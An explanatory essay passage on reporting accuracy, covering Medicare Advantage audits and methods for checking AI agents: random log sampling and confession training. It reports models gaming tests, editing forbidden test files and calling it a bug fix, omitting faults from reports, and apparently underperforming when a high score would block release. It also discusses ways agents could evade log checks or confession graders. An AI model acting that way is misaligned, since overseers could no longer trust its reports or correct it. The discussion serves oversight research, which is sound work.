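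CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage* (2023) adopted extrapolation, but a federal court struck the rule down in September 2025. Milliman's *Federal court vacates 2023 CMS final rule on RADV audits* (2025) says the judge objected to the rulemaking procedure and did not rule on the audit method. The government has appealed and is complying with the ruling during the appeal, according to RISE's *CMS update*. It is also continuing to audit payments for 2020 to 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down on RADV Audit Changes* (2026).

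The insurers object to the 2023 rule mainly because of errors in traditional Medicare's records, which are used to set the prices. Suppose an illness adds $10,000 to a patient's costs, but 10 of every 100 people with the code in traditional Medicare do not have the illness. The price is then the average extra cost per code, $9,000. A private plan with the same error rate receives $900,000 for 100 codes, which exactly covers the extra costs of the 90 patients who have the illness. If the plan must return the payments for the other 10 codes after an audit, it has $810,000 to cover $900,000 in costs.

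CMS decided in 2023 not to allow for this. In a court brief, America's Health Insurance Plans (2026), the insurers' trade group, argued that the public never had a chance to comment on that decision. The example is sound but incomplete, because traditional Medicare also leaves out many real diagnoses. Those gaps raise the payments to private plans, so a correction that accounted for them might go in either direction.

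In September 2026, federal auditors reported that two Medicare Advantage plans, run by Humana and UnitedHealthcare, had often exaggerated their members' health needs and received almost $180 million too much over two years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). Two months later, CMS proposed new audit rules that it estimates would recover about $9 billion for each year of payments, and the public can comment on them until 19 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*). The rules are part of a wider proposal that would also require private plans to report doctors and hospitals they suspect of fraud (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*).

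Even $9 billion is only about two fifths of the $22 billion that MedPAC attributes to high scores in 2026. Much of the rest may be money that an audit of medical records cannot recover, because the records support the diagnoses even though a doctor in traditional Medicare would not have bothered to code them.

### Sampling AI runs at random

AI developers can use a better external check. A computer can log what an agent does while it works, so nobody has to rely on notes the agent writes afterwards.

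Suppose a developer picks 200 of an agent's runs at random, and reviewers who compare them with the logs find faults in 20. The estimated fault rate is 10%, with a margin of error (at 95% confidence) of

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.042

or about 4 percentage points. The agent's reports play no part in this calculation, so the agent can't lower the estimate by disclosing less.

The same sample gives a rough estimate of how often reports disclose faults. If the reports mentioned the fault in 8 of the 20 faulty runs, the disclosure rate is 40%, but with only 20 cases the margin of error is about 21 points. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 370 faulty runs, or about 3,700 runs in all. A sample can also miss rare faults. If a serious fault occurs in 1% of runs, a sample of 200 has about a 13% chance of containing no example of it.

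A report can be true but leave out important information. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which models did programming tasks where one supplied test contradicted the instructions. Some models changed their programs to pass the faulty test, then truthfully reported that all the tests passed. The report clearly explained the conflict in only 72 of 264 cheating episodes (27%). In 18 episodes, one model edited the test file, which its instructions forbade, and described the edit as a bug fix.

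Log checks place no burden on honest agents, but the developer has to spend many hours reading. The checks work only if the developer chooses which runs to review after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't take more care on those runs. Software outside the agent's control also has to write the log, and the reviewers have to recognise faults. A deleted test is easy to recognise, but a subtly wrong analysis is much harder.

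### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove the reward that training can give a model for leaving faults out of its reports. After answering, the model is asked for a second report, called a *confession*. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any doubts. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the answer's score. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got for cheating and can get more by admitting it.

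OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of faults it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of its answers and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. The true figure is probably closer to 9%, because the tasks were designed to provoke misbehaviour.

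*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model usually won't learn to fool the second grader, which scores its confessions. Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick scores better. A false denial might also fool the confession grader half the time. But a model that knows how it cheated can show exactly what it did, and if that convinces the grader more than half the time, confessing scores better than denying.

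One experiment tested this with a deliberately weak grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. During training, the grader became worse at spotting bad answers, but the model's confessions became more honest, until it admitted nearly all its failures. Some of this improvement may have occurred because a model that has learned a trick can recognise it more easily when asked. Miscounted words are also unusually easy to verify once somebody points them out.

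The reasoning is weaker when the model claims nothing went wrong. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a LessWrong forum discussion, includes the objection that a false "this is fine" is as hard to check as the answer itself. A model that could predict which denials would succeed would have no reason to confess.

OpenAI found that in most cases where a model failed to confess a fault, it had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction or had not noticed its mistake. Honesty training can't make a model report a fault it doesn't know about.

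In their January 2026 follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became more likely to say plainly that it had broken an instruction. Before the training, it had often claimed to be unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, where a high score would stop the model's release, giving it a reason to do badly on purpose. It usually admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

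Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor that looks for misbehaviour. This often worked less well than giving the monitor the model's written reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. A confession follows a fixed form, so it may not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

The method depends on developers keeping the two scores separate. If they marked down answers because of what the model confessed, the model would again have an incentive not to confess. Training for honesty may also change how the model does its main work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in a small add-on that is switched off during ordinary work.

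### Keeping the criteria secret or changing them

In Kenya, secrecy helped somewhat, since showing participants the standard rule raised its typical error by 23%. Participants who had to guess how high earners use their phones tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though the results were too noisy to be sure. But these participants had only a few dollars at stake and a week to earn them, while a hospital chain has far more money at stake and far more time.

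Björkegren and colleagues also cite research from Colombia, where local officials learned the rule that decided who qualified for welfare programmes. The manipulation that followed was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget. People also respond to rules they only suspect exist. After an Indonesian census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer.

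Many companies combine secrecy with regular refitting, so that a rule changes before people have fully learned it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this in a case they chose to show how it can fail. The ordinary model's average squared error was 0.27 before anyone responded to it and 3,961 afterwards. The error fell to 626 after one refit and 8.4 after two, but took about 1,000 refits to reach 1.96. The manipulation-proof rule had an error of 1.94 without any refitting. When each refit of the ordinary model used only the latest data, the model swung back and forth and never settled.

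Changing the criteria has other drawbacks. Scores from different years can no longer be compared, as happened when the Foundation Model Transparency Index replaced or revised most of its items. Writers trying to comply have to keep learning new requirements, which is easier for organisations with specialist staff.

Keeping screening rules secret deprives honest writers of useful guidance. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine complained that Cigna had not specified the algorithms that would trigger a lower payment. Without that information, a doctor can't tell which true facts to include in a claim. Publishing the rules would help doctors fill real gaps in their records, but it would also help dishonest ones exaggerate. In some cases the law also limits secrecy. The EU's data protection rules give people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them.

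A payer or developer can avoid some of this conflict by publishing the criteria and keeping secret only which records it will check. Honest writers then know what to include, and nobody can prepare a particular record for inspection.

### Inflation, omission or both

| Measure | What it corrects | Main cost to accurate writers | How writers can adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut for every score | Inflation, on average | They lose money because of what others record | Record more than the cut assumes |
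| Dropping easily inflated codes | Inflation | Real illnesses go unpaid | Turn to codes that still count |
| Automatic downcoding | Inflation | Doctors with complicated patients lose most | Stay near the average, or list more diagnoses |
| Manipulation-proof scoring | Both in principle, if the analyst knows what additions and omissions cost | True facts that are easy to add count for less | Use tools that lower the cost of manipulation |
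| Audits against medical notes | Mostly inflation, though recovery audits also find underpayments | Time spent supplying charts | Write notes that support the codes |
| Random checks against logs | Both | Almost none | Act outside the log, or commit faults that reviewers won't recognise |
| Separate reward for confessions | Both, for faults the model knows about | An extra report, and some false confessions | Deny faults that are hard to verify |
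| Secret or changing criteria | Inflation, for a time | Less guidance on what to include | Infer the rule from past decisions |
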